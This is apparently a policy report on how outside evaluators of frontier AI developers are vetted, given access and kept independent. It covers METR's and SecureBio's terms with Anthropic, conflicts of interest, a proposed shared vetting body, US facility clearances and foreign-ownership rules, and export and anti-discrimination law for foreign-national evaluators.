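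1. Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for a narrow question, and the evaluator needs its approval to publish.
2. The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but the evaluator can publish an opinion on whether they were justified.
3. The evaluator has employee-like access, with the same publication rights as in the second stage.

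METR is the only evaluator in the third stage. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but has the final say on whether a passage belongs in one of the categories. METR can state publicly what access it actually received.

The stages describe how much an evaluator can see and publish, but Anthropic hasn't published a level of vetting for each one. SecureBio, the biological risk nonprofit, had only a weak right to publish its pilot review of Anthropic's February risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. But SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Its reviewers may have read material as dangerous as anything METR's six will see, in which case they would need vetting at least as careful.

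Little is public about how SecureBio or Accenture vets the people it sends. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute has named a minimum government check in its job advertisements, so anyone can look up what that check covers.

### What METR could publish

The six people given access could not make public everything they saw. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to stop rival developers from using its confidential information to speed up their own work.

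METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is broader than the predefined categories it announced in October, so the assessment may have run under different terms.

The redactions matter because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and researchers on both sides were very uncertain. METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who doubts either judgment can't examine all the evidence behind it.

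A developer doesn't always use its power to redact. METR published another review of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October under older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto and the right to redact any part. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic used neither. METR also recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report.

Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions is plausible, because a rival could learn from details of how AI speeds up research. But vetting could help in a way the October arrangement doesn't. If a second evaluator had staff Anthropic was willing to admit, they could read the redacted evidence and report whether they agreed with METR, without publishing the evidence.

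### Personal and financial ties

Since outsiders often have to rely on METR's account of what it saw, its ties to the companies matter as much as its ability to keep secrets. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and a contract with the EU AI Office. It tries to remove conflicts of interest and, in its reports on companies, discloses those that remain.

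METR's largest disclosed tie to the companies is free use of their models. It uses "significant free tokens", the units in which companies bill for AI use, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company could make that research more expensive by withdrawing them. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally, and a nonprofit that relies on free models for its everyday work comes uncomfortably close to such dependence. A cleaner arrangement would limit free access to evaluations and have METR's donors pay for the rest.

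Personal ties are harder to deal with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the same rule.

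The shared building is also a security problem. METR warns its staff about poorly soundproofed rooms, and someone in the next room at Constellation might work for a competitor of the company being discussed.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A month later, in the October terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over what the six publish, which partly addresses this criticism. But Anthropic admitted the six voluntarily, and no law requires it to renew the arrangement.

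METR discloses its staff's personal and professional ties to AI companies, while bank regulators prohibit many ties of this kind to the banks they oversee. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but it works badly when Anthropic has redacted the evidence needed to judge whether friendship influenced the result. A rule as strict as those in accounting could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, because they studied together, shared houses and changed jobs within a small field. METR could instead keep people off reviews of a company where they have a partner, relative, housemate or recent employer, and assign them to a different company. This would remove the ties most likely to affect a particular report, though not a general sympathy for the industry.

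Commercial evaluators have conflicts of their own. When Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, Stanciuc pointed out that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is therefore a customer, a paid contractor and a judge of Anthropic's safety. Its finances depend little on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic plans to invest over five years, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But the team doing the evaluations could depend much more on the contract, and its managers might not want to annoy a supplier that thousands of their colleagues rely on.

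### A common standard

An evaluator who works with several developers now faces a new set of terms at each one. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has proposed a shared framework in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators.

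Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

They rate each risk against six types of access, from sending the model questions to using the computers it runs on. They then propose technical, procedural and contractual protections and assign each one to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning them is useful because either side can otherwise assume the other has dealt with a problem.

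The seven categories describe what could go wrong, not who might cause it. An evaluator could expose a file by accident or on purpose, and the two cases would call for different responses. But the framework would make shared vetting easier, because one of its aims is for all developers to use the same language and levels of access. Google can't sensibly rely on a check that OpenAI accepted for "deep access" until the two companies agree on what deep access includes.

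Accreditation would go further, because a recognised body would examine an evaluation organisation and confirm that it was competent, independent and secure. The British government's CHECK scheme does something similar for companies that test public-sector computer systems by trying to break into them. Under CHECK, the government approves the company and requires its testers to have technical qualifications and security clearances. An accreditor could inspect a sample of METR's hiring records and confirm that its vetting was thorough, without METR having to publish the records.

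In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. This is a strong objection to accrediting evaluators' technical methods now, but a much weaker one to accrediting their vetting, because employers and governments have long checked identities, references and criminal records.

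The third possibility is a body that vets individuals and gives each one a result that several companies accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly refuses 5% of honest evaluators and misses half of the thieves. Someone applies to all six companies that signed the White House accord. They face either six independent checks or a single shared one:

| | Six separate checks | One shared check |
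|---|---|---|
| Honest evaluator gets into all six | 74% | 95% |
| Honest evaluator gets into none | Almost never | 5% |
| Thief gets into at least one | 98% | 50% |
| Thief gets into all six | 2% | 50% |

In reality, six companies would search many of the same records and make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller than the table shows. A shared body would still make vetting easier for most honest evaluators and make it harder for a thief to succeed by trying one company after another. But each of its mistakes would affect access to all six companies. An honest person it refused would be shut out of the whole industry, and a thief it passed could choose which company to steal from.

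A shared vetting body would need a proper appeal process. It should give companies only a result and an expiry date, and delete most of its own files once the time for an appeal had passed. Companies would still have to limit what each approved person could access. If six competitors agreed to turn away anyone the body refused, they might face an antitrust challenge. A body created by law would reduce that risk.

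Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators. It will cover funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. The reported topics don't include vetting, although a government that pays for evaluators will probably want to know who vetted them.

### Matching the checks to the access

The same check for everyone would be too heavy for a researcher who sends questions to a released model, and too light for one who reads training plans. A shared body could use four levels, each adding to the checks of the one above:

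| What the evaluator can reach | Checks on the person | Main limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| Released models with their usual safeguards | None beyond those for ordinary customers | A normal account |
| Unreleased models, or models with safeguards off | Identity check in person, references, criminal record | A monitored account that expires; no downloads |
| Unredacted risk reports, training methods or embedded work | Seven years of jobs and study, an interview about foreign governments and money troubles, yearly renewal | Company hardware, named projects |
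| Model weights, or access deep enough to reconstruct them | A state check for links to foreign intelligence services | Work on site, with a second person present and no copying |

Evaluators at every level except the first would also declare their financial and personal ties to the company. Those declarations should go to someone who decides which reviews each evaluator can work on. That decision should be separate from the one about whether the evaluator can be trusted to keep secrets. Anyone who needed classified information would still need a clearance.

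The number of questions increases most at the third level, where limits on access give the least protection. The government check at the fourth level would require a new law in the United States. Until then, a company could keep outside evaluators away from the weights and have its own staff run any tests that need the weights while an evaluator watches.

Suppose a developer asks the virologist with a brother in Shanghai to grade an unreleased model's answers to laboratory questions. She falls under the second level, where nobody needs to ask about her brother. If she later reads the company's unredacted analysis of which pathogens the model could help someone make, she moves to the third level, where an interviewer would ask what her brother does and whether anyone has ever approached her through him. A vague worry about China shouldn't be enough to refuse her. The body could instead ask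 her to report any future approach, and the developer could show her only the chapters she needs.

The six people from METR would belong at the third level, unless their tools also give them access to the model weights. SecureBio's reviewers would belong there too, even though Anthropic gives them weaker publication rights. An embedded evaluator who sees many kinds of information should go through the check required for the most sensitive kind.

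Vetting could easily take too long for the scheme to work. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators sometimes get less than a week with a new model. A third-level check takes longer than that. Even the EU code's 20 business days would leave little time for testing if vetting began on the first day. The shared body would have to approve people in advance and keep their approval valid as they moved between developers. In an emergency, it could let an expert without approval help at the second level, with an approved colleague passing on only what the expert needed to know.

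Developers would also have a reason to label too much as third- or fourth-level material, since fewer people can examine material at each higher level. The vetting body should therefore set the levels, and an evaluator should be able to ask it to move a document to a lower one.

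## Can a nonprofit evaluator get a facility clearance?

A nonprofit evaluator can get a facility clearance, but only if the US government needs it to have one, and usually only if Americans run it. Despite its name, a facility clearance applies to an organisation, not a building. It is the government's decision that the organisation may have access to classified information, and it depends mostly on who owns, runs and funds the organisation. An evaluator's staff normally need their employer to have one, in addition to their own clearances. Even if the virologist got her Top Secret clearance, her nonprofit couldn't take on the classified study as a contractor without a facility clearance.

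### What the government requires

The main rules are in the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations. DCSA, the agency that investigates individuals, also applies these rules to organisations for the War Department and many other agencies. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the conditions for approval. A nonprofit would go through roughly these steps:

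1. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, sponsors the nonprofit for work that requires classified information. The nonprofit can't apply for itself.
2. The nonprofit shows that it is organised under US law, is located in the United States and has a record of lawful conduct. A British evaluator would need a separate American organisation.
3. It names a senior management official with ultimate authority over its operations, a security officer, and an official responsible for insider threats. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. All the holders need clearances at the organisation's level, and with rare exceptions they must be US citizens.
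4. It lists everyone else who could influence its management or its classified work, including directors. DCSA decides which of them need clearances, and the board formally excludes the others from classified information.
5. It starts an insider threat programme, which collects and reports signs that someone with a clearance may be a danger.
6. It declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328 and signs a security agreement with the government.
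7. If it wants to keep classified material at its office, it gets separate approval for storage. Many organisations never do. About 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40% of the total, hold no classified material on site, according to GAO figures that Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, reports.

A contract that only calls for background checks doesn't establish a need for access to classified information, so METR couldn't get a facility clearance just to reassure Anthropic. But if a developer held a facility clearance and a classified government contract, it could sponsor an evaluator to work on that contract. The evaluator's access would then depend partly on a company it might have to criticise.

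The government charges no fee for a facility clearance and pays for the investigations. The nonprofit pays for the security officer's time, staff training and any safes, alarms or classified computers. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018) explains that the government makes no general promise to reimburse these costs. A nonprofit may recover some of them through its contract price, but it would have to start spending before the contract brought in any money.

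DCSA publishes no average time for approval. According to Jones, the nonprofit must submit its forms within 20 days of DCSA accepting the sponsorship, and its managers' investigation requests and fingerprints within 45 days. It must then wait for the managers' clearances. A contractor's Top Secret case usually takes eight months, so if the requests went in on day 45, the managers would be cleared more than nine months after DCSA accepted the sponsorship. Managers who already had clearances could avoid most of this wait, and DCSA can grant interim approval.

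Mistakes add more time. DCSA returned 67% of the packages it received because they were incomplete, according to a December 2025 newsletter that Jones cites. Many applicants had sent a chart of their staff instead of a chart of the legal entities that control the organisation.

### Nine questions about foreign ties

The government won't clear an organisation while it is under unresolved foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). An organisation is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to affect the organisation's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, whether or not it has used that power.

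DCSA starts with the nine yes-or-no questions on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a newer revision from February, so an applicant should check the current wording. The War Department also uses the form for some contracts without classified work. In May, it proposed new contracting rules on foreign influence, with public comment open until 6 July, according to the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026).

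Suppose the virologist's employer is a California nonprofit with 60 staff, an annual income of $15 million and no debts. Its chief executive is British. Two of its seven directors are not US citizens: a German professor who works in Munich and an Indian engineer with a green card. A Dutch foundation gives the nonprofit $3 million a year, a fifth of its income, and the UK AI Security Institute pays it another $600,000 for research.

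| Question on the form | What a nonprofit should look for | This nonprofit's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a foreign person own 5% or more of the organisation? | Usually nothing, since donors don't own shares | No |
| 2. Does it own 10% or more of anything foreign? | A sister charity or subsidiary abroad | No |
| 3. Are any directors or managers foreign? | Trustees and executives, including green card holders | Yes: the chief executive and two directors |
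| 4. Can a foreign person control appointments or decisions? | Executive powers, or a donor's right to choose a director | Yes: the chief executive |
| 5. Does it have foreign contracts, grants or other arrangements? | Grants, evaluation contracts, research partnerships and visa sponsorships | Yes: the foundation and the British institute |
| 6. Does it owe anything to a foreign person? | Loans, and perhaps grants it might have to repay | No |
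| 7. Does 5% of its income come from one foreign source, or 15% from all of them? | Gifts and grants as well as fees | Yes to both: 20% and 24% |
| 8. Do any directors or managers also work for foreign persons? | University posts, consulting and seats on foreign charities' boards | Yes: the German professor |
| 9. Could a foreign person influence it in any other way? | A donor's informal say over research | No, if the foundation has none |

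The nonprofit answers yes to five of the nine questions, but none of those answers leads to automatic refusal. DCSA considers them together, along with the sensitivity of the work, the countries involved and those countries' record of spying on the United States. DCSA would probably be much less concerned about a Dutch foundation than a Chinese one.

Almost any evaluator that works internationally would have to answer yes to question 5, because the question has no minimum amount. An organisation with many small foreign dealings unrelated to defence can summarise them by country, but must always identify foreign suppliers of services such as computing, recruitment and legal advice. Nonprofits must also break down any foreign membership by country and describe any special rights that foreigners have. METR would have to answer yes to question 5 because it receives funding from the UK AI Security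 Institute and has a contract with the EU AI Office, even though both bodies do the kind of oversight METR exists to support.

### Ways to reduce foreign influence

If DCSA finds a problem, the organisation has 30 days to propose a plan, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014). It can appeal to the agency's director within 30 days if it disagrees with the finding or with the remedy. Five kinds of formal agreement are common, and most of them assume that a foreigner owns shares:

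- A board resolution is the lightest. The board identifies the foreign party, promises to keep it away from classified information and confirms this every year. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor with 10% of the voting stock and no right to choose a director. Slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, describe a "special" board resolution for risks that come from influence. ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* calls this the most common plan. It is also the best fit for most nonprofits.
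- A security control agreement is for cases where a foreign party has a right to a seat on the board but doesn't control the organisation. It would suit a nonprofit whose foreign donor could appoint a director. The board must add at least one American with a clearance and no previous connection to the organisation.
- A special security agreement allows a foreign owner who does have control to keep a minority of the board. It could work for the American branch of a foreign charity. Access to Top Secret and some other tightly protected information normally also requires a finding that this serves the national interest.
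- Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands its votes to Americans whom the government has approved and cleared. A voting trust also transfers legal title to the shares. A nonprofit without shares has nothing to hand over. If a foreign parent has the legal right to elect the nonprofit's board, lawyers might be able to adapt one of these agreements, but changing the nonprofit's bylaws would probably be simpler.

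When foreign influence doesn't come from ownership, DCSA can also accept practical changes, such as ending a contract, reducing foreign income or physically separating the team that does classified work.

### What the invented nonprofit would have to change

The chief executive is the biggest obstacle. Under every FOCI plan, US citizens living in the United States must hold the management posts that require clearances. These posts include the senior management official, who can't delegate accountability for the organisation. A board resolution therefore can't solve the problem if a British chief executive actually runs the organisation.

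The British chief executive could resign, or wait several years to become a US citizen. A more realistic option is to appoint an American as president, with the final say over budgets, staff and classified work, and make the Briton head of research. The board would then certify that the Briton will have no access to classified information and can't harm the organisation's classified work. That certification would be false if people kept taking the important decisions to the Briton.

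The two foreign directors could probably stay on the board, but the board would exclude them from classified information, and they would leave the room when their colleagues discussed it. The nonprofit might also have to set aside a work area that its foreign staff couldn't enter.

It is harder to predict what would happen to the Dutch foundation's money, because the rules set no maximum. The nonprofit might only have to show that it could survive without the grant and that the foundation has no say over research or staff. To answer no to the first part of question 7, it would have to cut the grant below $750,000 and find more than $2.25 million elsewhere. If its sponsoring agency filled that gap, the nonprofit would get about 15% of its income from the US government. AI companies could easily afford to fill it, but then the nonprofit would depend on the companies it evaluates.

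These changes would make the nonprofit less independent of the American government. If its president lost their clearance, the nonprofit would have to replace them or risk losing its own, and courts rarely question decisions to revoke a clearance. DCSA can also end a facility clearance when the organisation no longer needs classified information, so an agency annoyed by the nonprofit's public reports could put its clearance at risk by no longer giving it classified work, without accusing it of anything.

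Inspections would be a problem for developers as well. DCSA can inspect any area or container that a cleared organisation controls, without notice. An evaluator's office may hold confidential documents from several AI companies, which might reasonably want to know what government inspectors could see. Keeping classified work and developers' documents in separate premises would help but cost more.

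None of this gives the government the right to edit the nonprofit's unclassified reports. The FOCI review also addresses a real danger, because a foreign government could use a friendly foundation to influence what an evaluator investigates or how harshly it judges American companies. A nonprofit's ordinary conflict-of-interest declarations might miss a loan condition or a donor's informal power over appointments. But the review looks only for foreign influence, so an evaluator funded entirely by OpenAI could answer no to all nine questions.

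### Clearing people without clearing the organisation

If an agency needs only the virologist, it doesn't have to clear her employer. Part 117 leaves agencies free to use their own procedures to give individuals, including consultants they hire directly, access to classified information. Several other arrangements are possible, but some still require a facility clearance.

| Arrangement | Does the nonprofit need a facility clearance? | Main drawback |
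|---|---|---|
| The agency hires her as a consultant | No | Her colleagues can't check her classified work |
| A cleared contractor hires her as a consultant | No | She works for the contractor, under its security rules |
| The nonprofit lends her to the agency | No | She works under government direction, perhaps for years |
| The nonprofit's staff work at a government site | Usually yes | It saves on storage but little else |
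| A subsidiary does the classified work | The subsidiary does; the government may exclude the parent | The parent has to stay out of that work |
| The nonprofit gets a limited clearance for one contract | Yes, but a narrower one | The government allows it only in unusual cases |

A cleared contractor would have to hire and pay the virologist directly. It can't request a clearance for a subcontractor's employee, so the nonprofit couldn't bill the contractor for her time. She could take classified material off the contractor's premises only on authorised visits.

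A seconded evaluator would stay on the nonprofit's staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. She would have the same access as the officials around her and could learn how they make decisions. But during the secondment she would be doing the government's own work, so the nonprofit couldn't present her findings as an outside check on the government.

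Even at a government site, a contractor's employees can't see classified information until their employer has a facility clearance, so the nonprofit would still have to replace its chief executive. But if the base or agency treats the contractor's staff as visitors and supervises their security, the contractor doesn't have to build secure rooms. This matters for the virologist's study, since people may discuss compartmented intelligence only in specially approved rooms.

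A subsidiary would let the nonprofit keep its chief executive. Some organisations set up separate companies for government work, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile then allows the government to exclude the parent from classified information instead of granting it a clearance, provided that the subsidiary does all the classified work.

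The hypothetical nonprofit could put the virologist and four colleagues in a subsidiary with an American director and an American board. The parent would keep the Dutch grant and continue evaluating companies' models under its own name. The subsidiary would still have to declare its parent's foreign ties, and DCSA might ask for a board resolution or more separation. The subsidiary would also need its own security officer and insider threat official, although one person could do both jobs. That is a lot of administration for one study, but it could be worthwhile for a multi-year programme.

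Of these options, only a limited clearance might let the Briton stay in charge of an organisation doing classified work. In exceptional cases, an organisation can get one for a single contract without resolving its foreign ties. The agency must say that the access is essential, and the United States normally needs a security agreement with the country behind the foreign influence. Managers other than the security officer can then be citizens of that country if that country vouches for them. This arrangement would be awkward for the nonprofit because its foreign ties come from Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and India.

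For a single study, the best option is for the agency to hire the virologist directly, which is least disruptive and lets the nonprofit keep its foreign staff and donors. But the nonprofit couldn't endorse conclusions that nobody else there had been able to read. If it wanted two or three people to check each other's work, the agency would have to hire all of them.

The nonprofit also couldn't get a large group of staff cleared in advance for future studies, because Part 117 forbids contractors to build up a "cache" of cleared employees.

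### AI evaluators that do classified work

There is no public sign that METR or SecureBio has a facility clearance. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because the rules forbid organisations from using a facility clearance for advertising. Organisations are allowed to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, so job advertisements are often a better clue.

A nonprofit can get a facility clearance. RAND, a nonprofit that studies AI risks and runs federally funded research centres, has done classified work for decades. But RAND developed around government contracts, and a recently founded evaluator with foreign leaders and donors would have to change much more to get the same access.

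Accenture, an Irish company, has a separate American subsidiary, Accenture Federal Services, that does classified work. The hypothetical nonprofit could use a similar arrangement. Accenture is also sending embedded evaluators to Anthropic, but they come from a different part of the business, Faculty, and nothing in the published terms suggests that they will do classified work.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, put its software on a classified Army network in 2023. In 2024 the Pentagon hired it to develop ways of testing language models for military use. In 2025 Meta, which has since signed the White House accord, bought 49% of Scale. Scale would have to list a foreign investor with a stake that size in its answer to question 1, but it doesn't have to list Meta, because Meta is American.

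## Can foreign nationals work as overseers?

Foreign nationals can work as overseers of American AI companies if the work doesn't require a security clearance, which normally only US citizens can get. For ordinary evaluation work, export rules and discrimination law matter more than clearance rules. Export rules can stop a developer from showing some technology to foreign nationals, while discrimination law can stop an employer from excluding them.

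### How many AI researchers are foreign?

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to a Georgetown University estimate in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). This is the best-known American figure, but it combines birthplace with education and includes people who moved from Beijing as children and have been US citizens for decades. Leading researchers may also differ considerably from the staff of evaluation nonprofits. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, from the same Georgetown centre, found that about 74% of top American AI researchers had held university posts and that most were late in their careers or retired.

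Hu reported an older estimate in the South China Morning Post that 59% of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad. The estimate covers only birthplace, not citizenship.

The data on citizenship are much worse. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 AI workers in fiscal year 2024 records for the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. But estimates of the whole American AI workforce range from about 40,000 to 285,000, so that count doesn't yield a reliable percentage. It also omits foreign nationals on other visas, such as the many Canadians who work on a separate visa under a trade agreement.

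There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for Britain, or for evaluators in either country. But foreigners do hold senior positions in the field. The European Commission's list of scientific advisers on AI includes Adam Gleave, a Briton who co-founded the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI in Berkeley, and Marius Hobbhahn, a German who co-founded Apollo Research in London.

### What export rules restrict

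If an American engineer in Berkeley explains a controlled chip-making process to a German colleague at the next desk, US law treats the conversation as an export to Germany. The employer needs a licence for this "deemed export" if it would need one to send the same information to Germany.

The rules classify people by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Someone who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens, green card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign, so they need no licence.

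A deemed export needs a licence only if the rules control the technology for the recipient's country. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it remained legally in force. The Commerce Department removed the entry for weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

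The list now appears to have no entry specifically for model weights or training methods. A training document could still contain controlled technology, such as the design of an advanced chip. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring a licence, without changing the list.

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring any foreign national, anywhere, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

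Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a second letter, sent on 26 June, that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. A foreign evaluator at an outside nonprofit would have been exempt only if the nonprofit was one of those partners. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, but it could send another letter.

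Lawyers doubt that the June letter was legal. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely isn't an export. Harvard Law Review makes a similar argument about sending prompts to a model, noting that the user never sees the weights or source code. On its reading, though, giving someone the weights probably is a "release" of technology. An evaluator who works through an interface therefore has a much better legal argument than one who handles the weights.

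### A Canadian and a Chinese citizen in Berkeley

Suppose two evaluators at a Berkeley nonprofit, one Canadian and one Chinese, ask a developer to let them examine the weights of an unreleased model. Both have work visas but not green cards.

| Situation | Canadian | Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the weights under the rules in force now | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
| The same, after a new letter like the one in June | Licence | Licence |
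| A test that could reveal controlled civilian technology | Often no licence, because of exceptions for partner countries | Usually a licence |
| A test that could reveal controlled military information | Government authorisation | Almost certain refusal |
| Any of these, after getting a green card | No export licence | No export licence |

The answer in the first row depends on what the weights contain and who the developer is dealing with. For example, a developer would need a licence if it knew that an evaluator was working for Chinese military intelligence. The developer can also refuse both people for its own security reasons.

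The two cases differ once the evaluators start using the model. Suppose they switch off its safeguards and ask how to make a nerve agent more stable. The answer could be controlled information, even if the weights are not. The Chinese evaluator's employer would have to apply for an individual licence, submit a résumé and keep the evaluator away from the controlled work until the government decided. Just Security notes that Chinese nationals have no exception like the one for partner countries.

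If the answer counted as military technical data, it would fall under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs. The department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. Earlier citizenships also count under ITAR, so a Canadian who had given up Chinese citizenship could still be denied a licence.

A developer can't always tell in advance which rules will apply to a model's answer. Just Security therefore suggests keeping some foreign staff off tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the model for other work.

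### Classified work without citizenship

A foreign national who needs classified information can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which covers specific material for one project. If the virologist had never become a US citizen, this wouldn't be enough for her study of foreign weapons programmes, because the study requires Top Secret and compartmented information and the authorisation goes no higher than Secret. It also excludes intelligence information and communications security, according to ClearanceJobs (2018), so it probably wouldn't let a foreign cryptographer examine the National Security Agency's classified tests.

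She might qualify if the study were classified no higher than Secret and used no intelligence information. STIG Viewer (2026), a website that reproduces Defense Department security checklists, says that the department allows foreign nationals such access in "rare circumstances". The person must not represent a foreign government and must have an unusual skill that a specific project urgently needs. There must also be no US citizen available to do the work who has a clearance or could get one.

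A foreign national needs a lot of paperwork to get even limited access. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* requires her employer to get an export licence or an official decision that the government may disclose the material to her. A senior official responsible for the contract must support the application. She then goes through the same level of investigation as for a Top Secret clearance. She can't start early on interim access, and a US citizen with a clearance must keep control of the classified material.

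The law firm Tully Rinckey adds that the employer must justify the authorisation again at least once a year, and that the holder can't appeal if the government revokes it on eligibility grounds. The government doesn't seem to publish how many of these authorisations it grants. Given these conditions, an evaluator shouldn't plan a research programme around getting one.

NATO contracts have a separate route. A Canadian working for a cleared American company can see NATO's classified information for a particular contract if Canada confirms that the person has the right clearance. This route covers only NATO's information, but it shows that the United States will sometimes rely on an ally's vetting.

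### When can an employer insist on citizens?

An employer can't avoid all this by advertising for "US citizens only", because the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) says that export rules don't justify such discrimination. The rules let green card holders, refugees and people with asylum see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens, and they contain no hiring requirements. The department reached a settlement with General Motors after finding that the company had discriminated against non-citizens while trying to comply with export rules.

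An exception applies when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. In practice:

- An evaluator can restrict a job to citizens if the job is on a classified contract that requires a clearance.
- A developer can't do so just because the job involves model weights or export-controlled technology. It can ask candidates for that job whether they would need a licence.
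- A developer can't do so because it thinks citizens are more loyal.
- The White House accord doesn't help, because it isn't law.

People on temporary visas have less protection. The ban on citizenship discrimination covers only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and some green card holders, as Greenberg Traurig explains, so neither of the Berkeley evaluators could rely on it. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects them both from discrimination by national origin. If an employer turned down the Chinese evaluator and hired the Canadian for the same job on the same kind of visa, it would need a better explanation than a general suspicion of China. A real licensing obstacle might be enough. Title VII also has an exception for jobs with security requirements under a statute or executive order.

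The law is less clear when a developer gives access to an evaluator employed by another organization, such as a nonprofit, because the developer isn't hiring anyone. If the developer asks the nonprofit to send only American-born staff, the nonprofit could break Title VII by complying, since the law covers how employers assign work as well as whom they hire. A developer that rejected an independent consultant could face a claim under section 1981, an older civil rights law on contracts that courts have applied to some discrimination against non-citizens. A developer would face less legal risk if it set a security requirement that anyone could meet and explained which access required it.

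### The European approach

The European Union does use nationality quotas, but mainly to represent its member countries. The AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the EU AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of European Economic Area countries (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also calls for one to three members from each of those countries, if enough qualified people apply.

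Of the 60 current members, 11 come from outside the area, one short of the maximum. Two each come from the United States, Britain and Canada, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. All of them must be independent of AI providers. They sign confidentiality declarations, and the Commission publishes their names, CVs and interests.

Panel members don't automatically get access to a developer's secrets. A member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a company, but needs the support of a third of the panel. Only the members working on that task may see the information, and they must first explain how they will protect it. The European Commission can consider security concerns when it assigns tasks, and the AI Office can refuse a request if it foresees a risk to confidentiality. The Chinese member can therefore give scientific advice without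 the Commission having to show that person every document.

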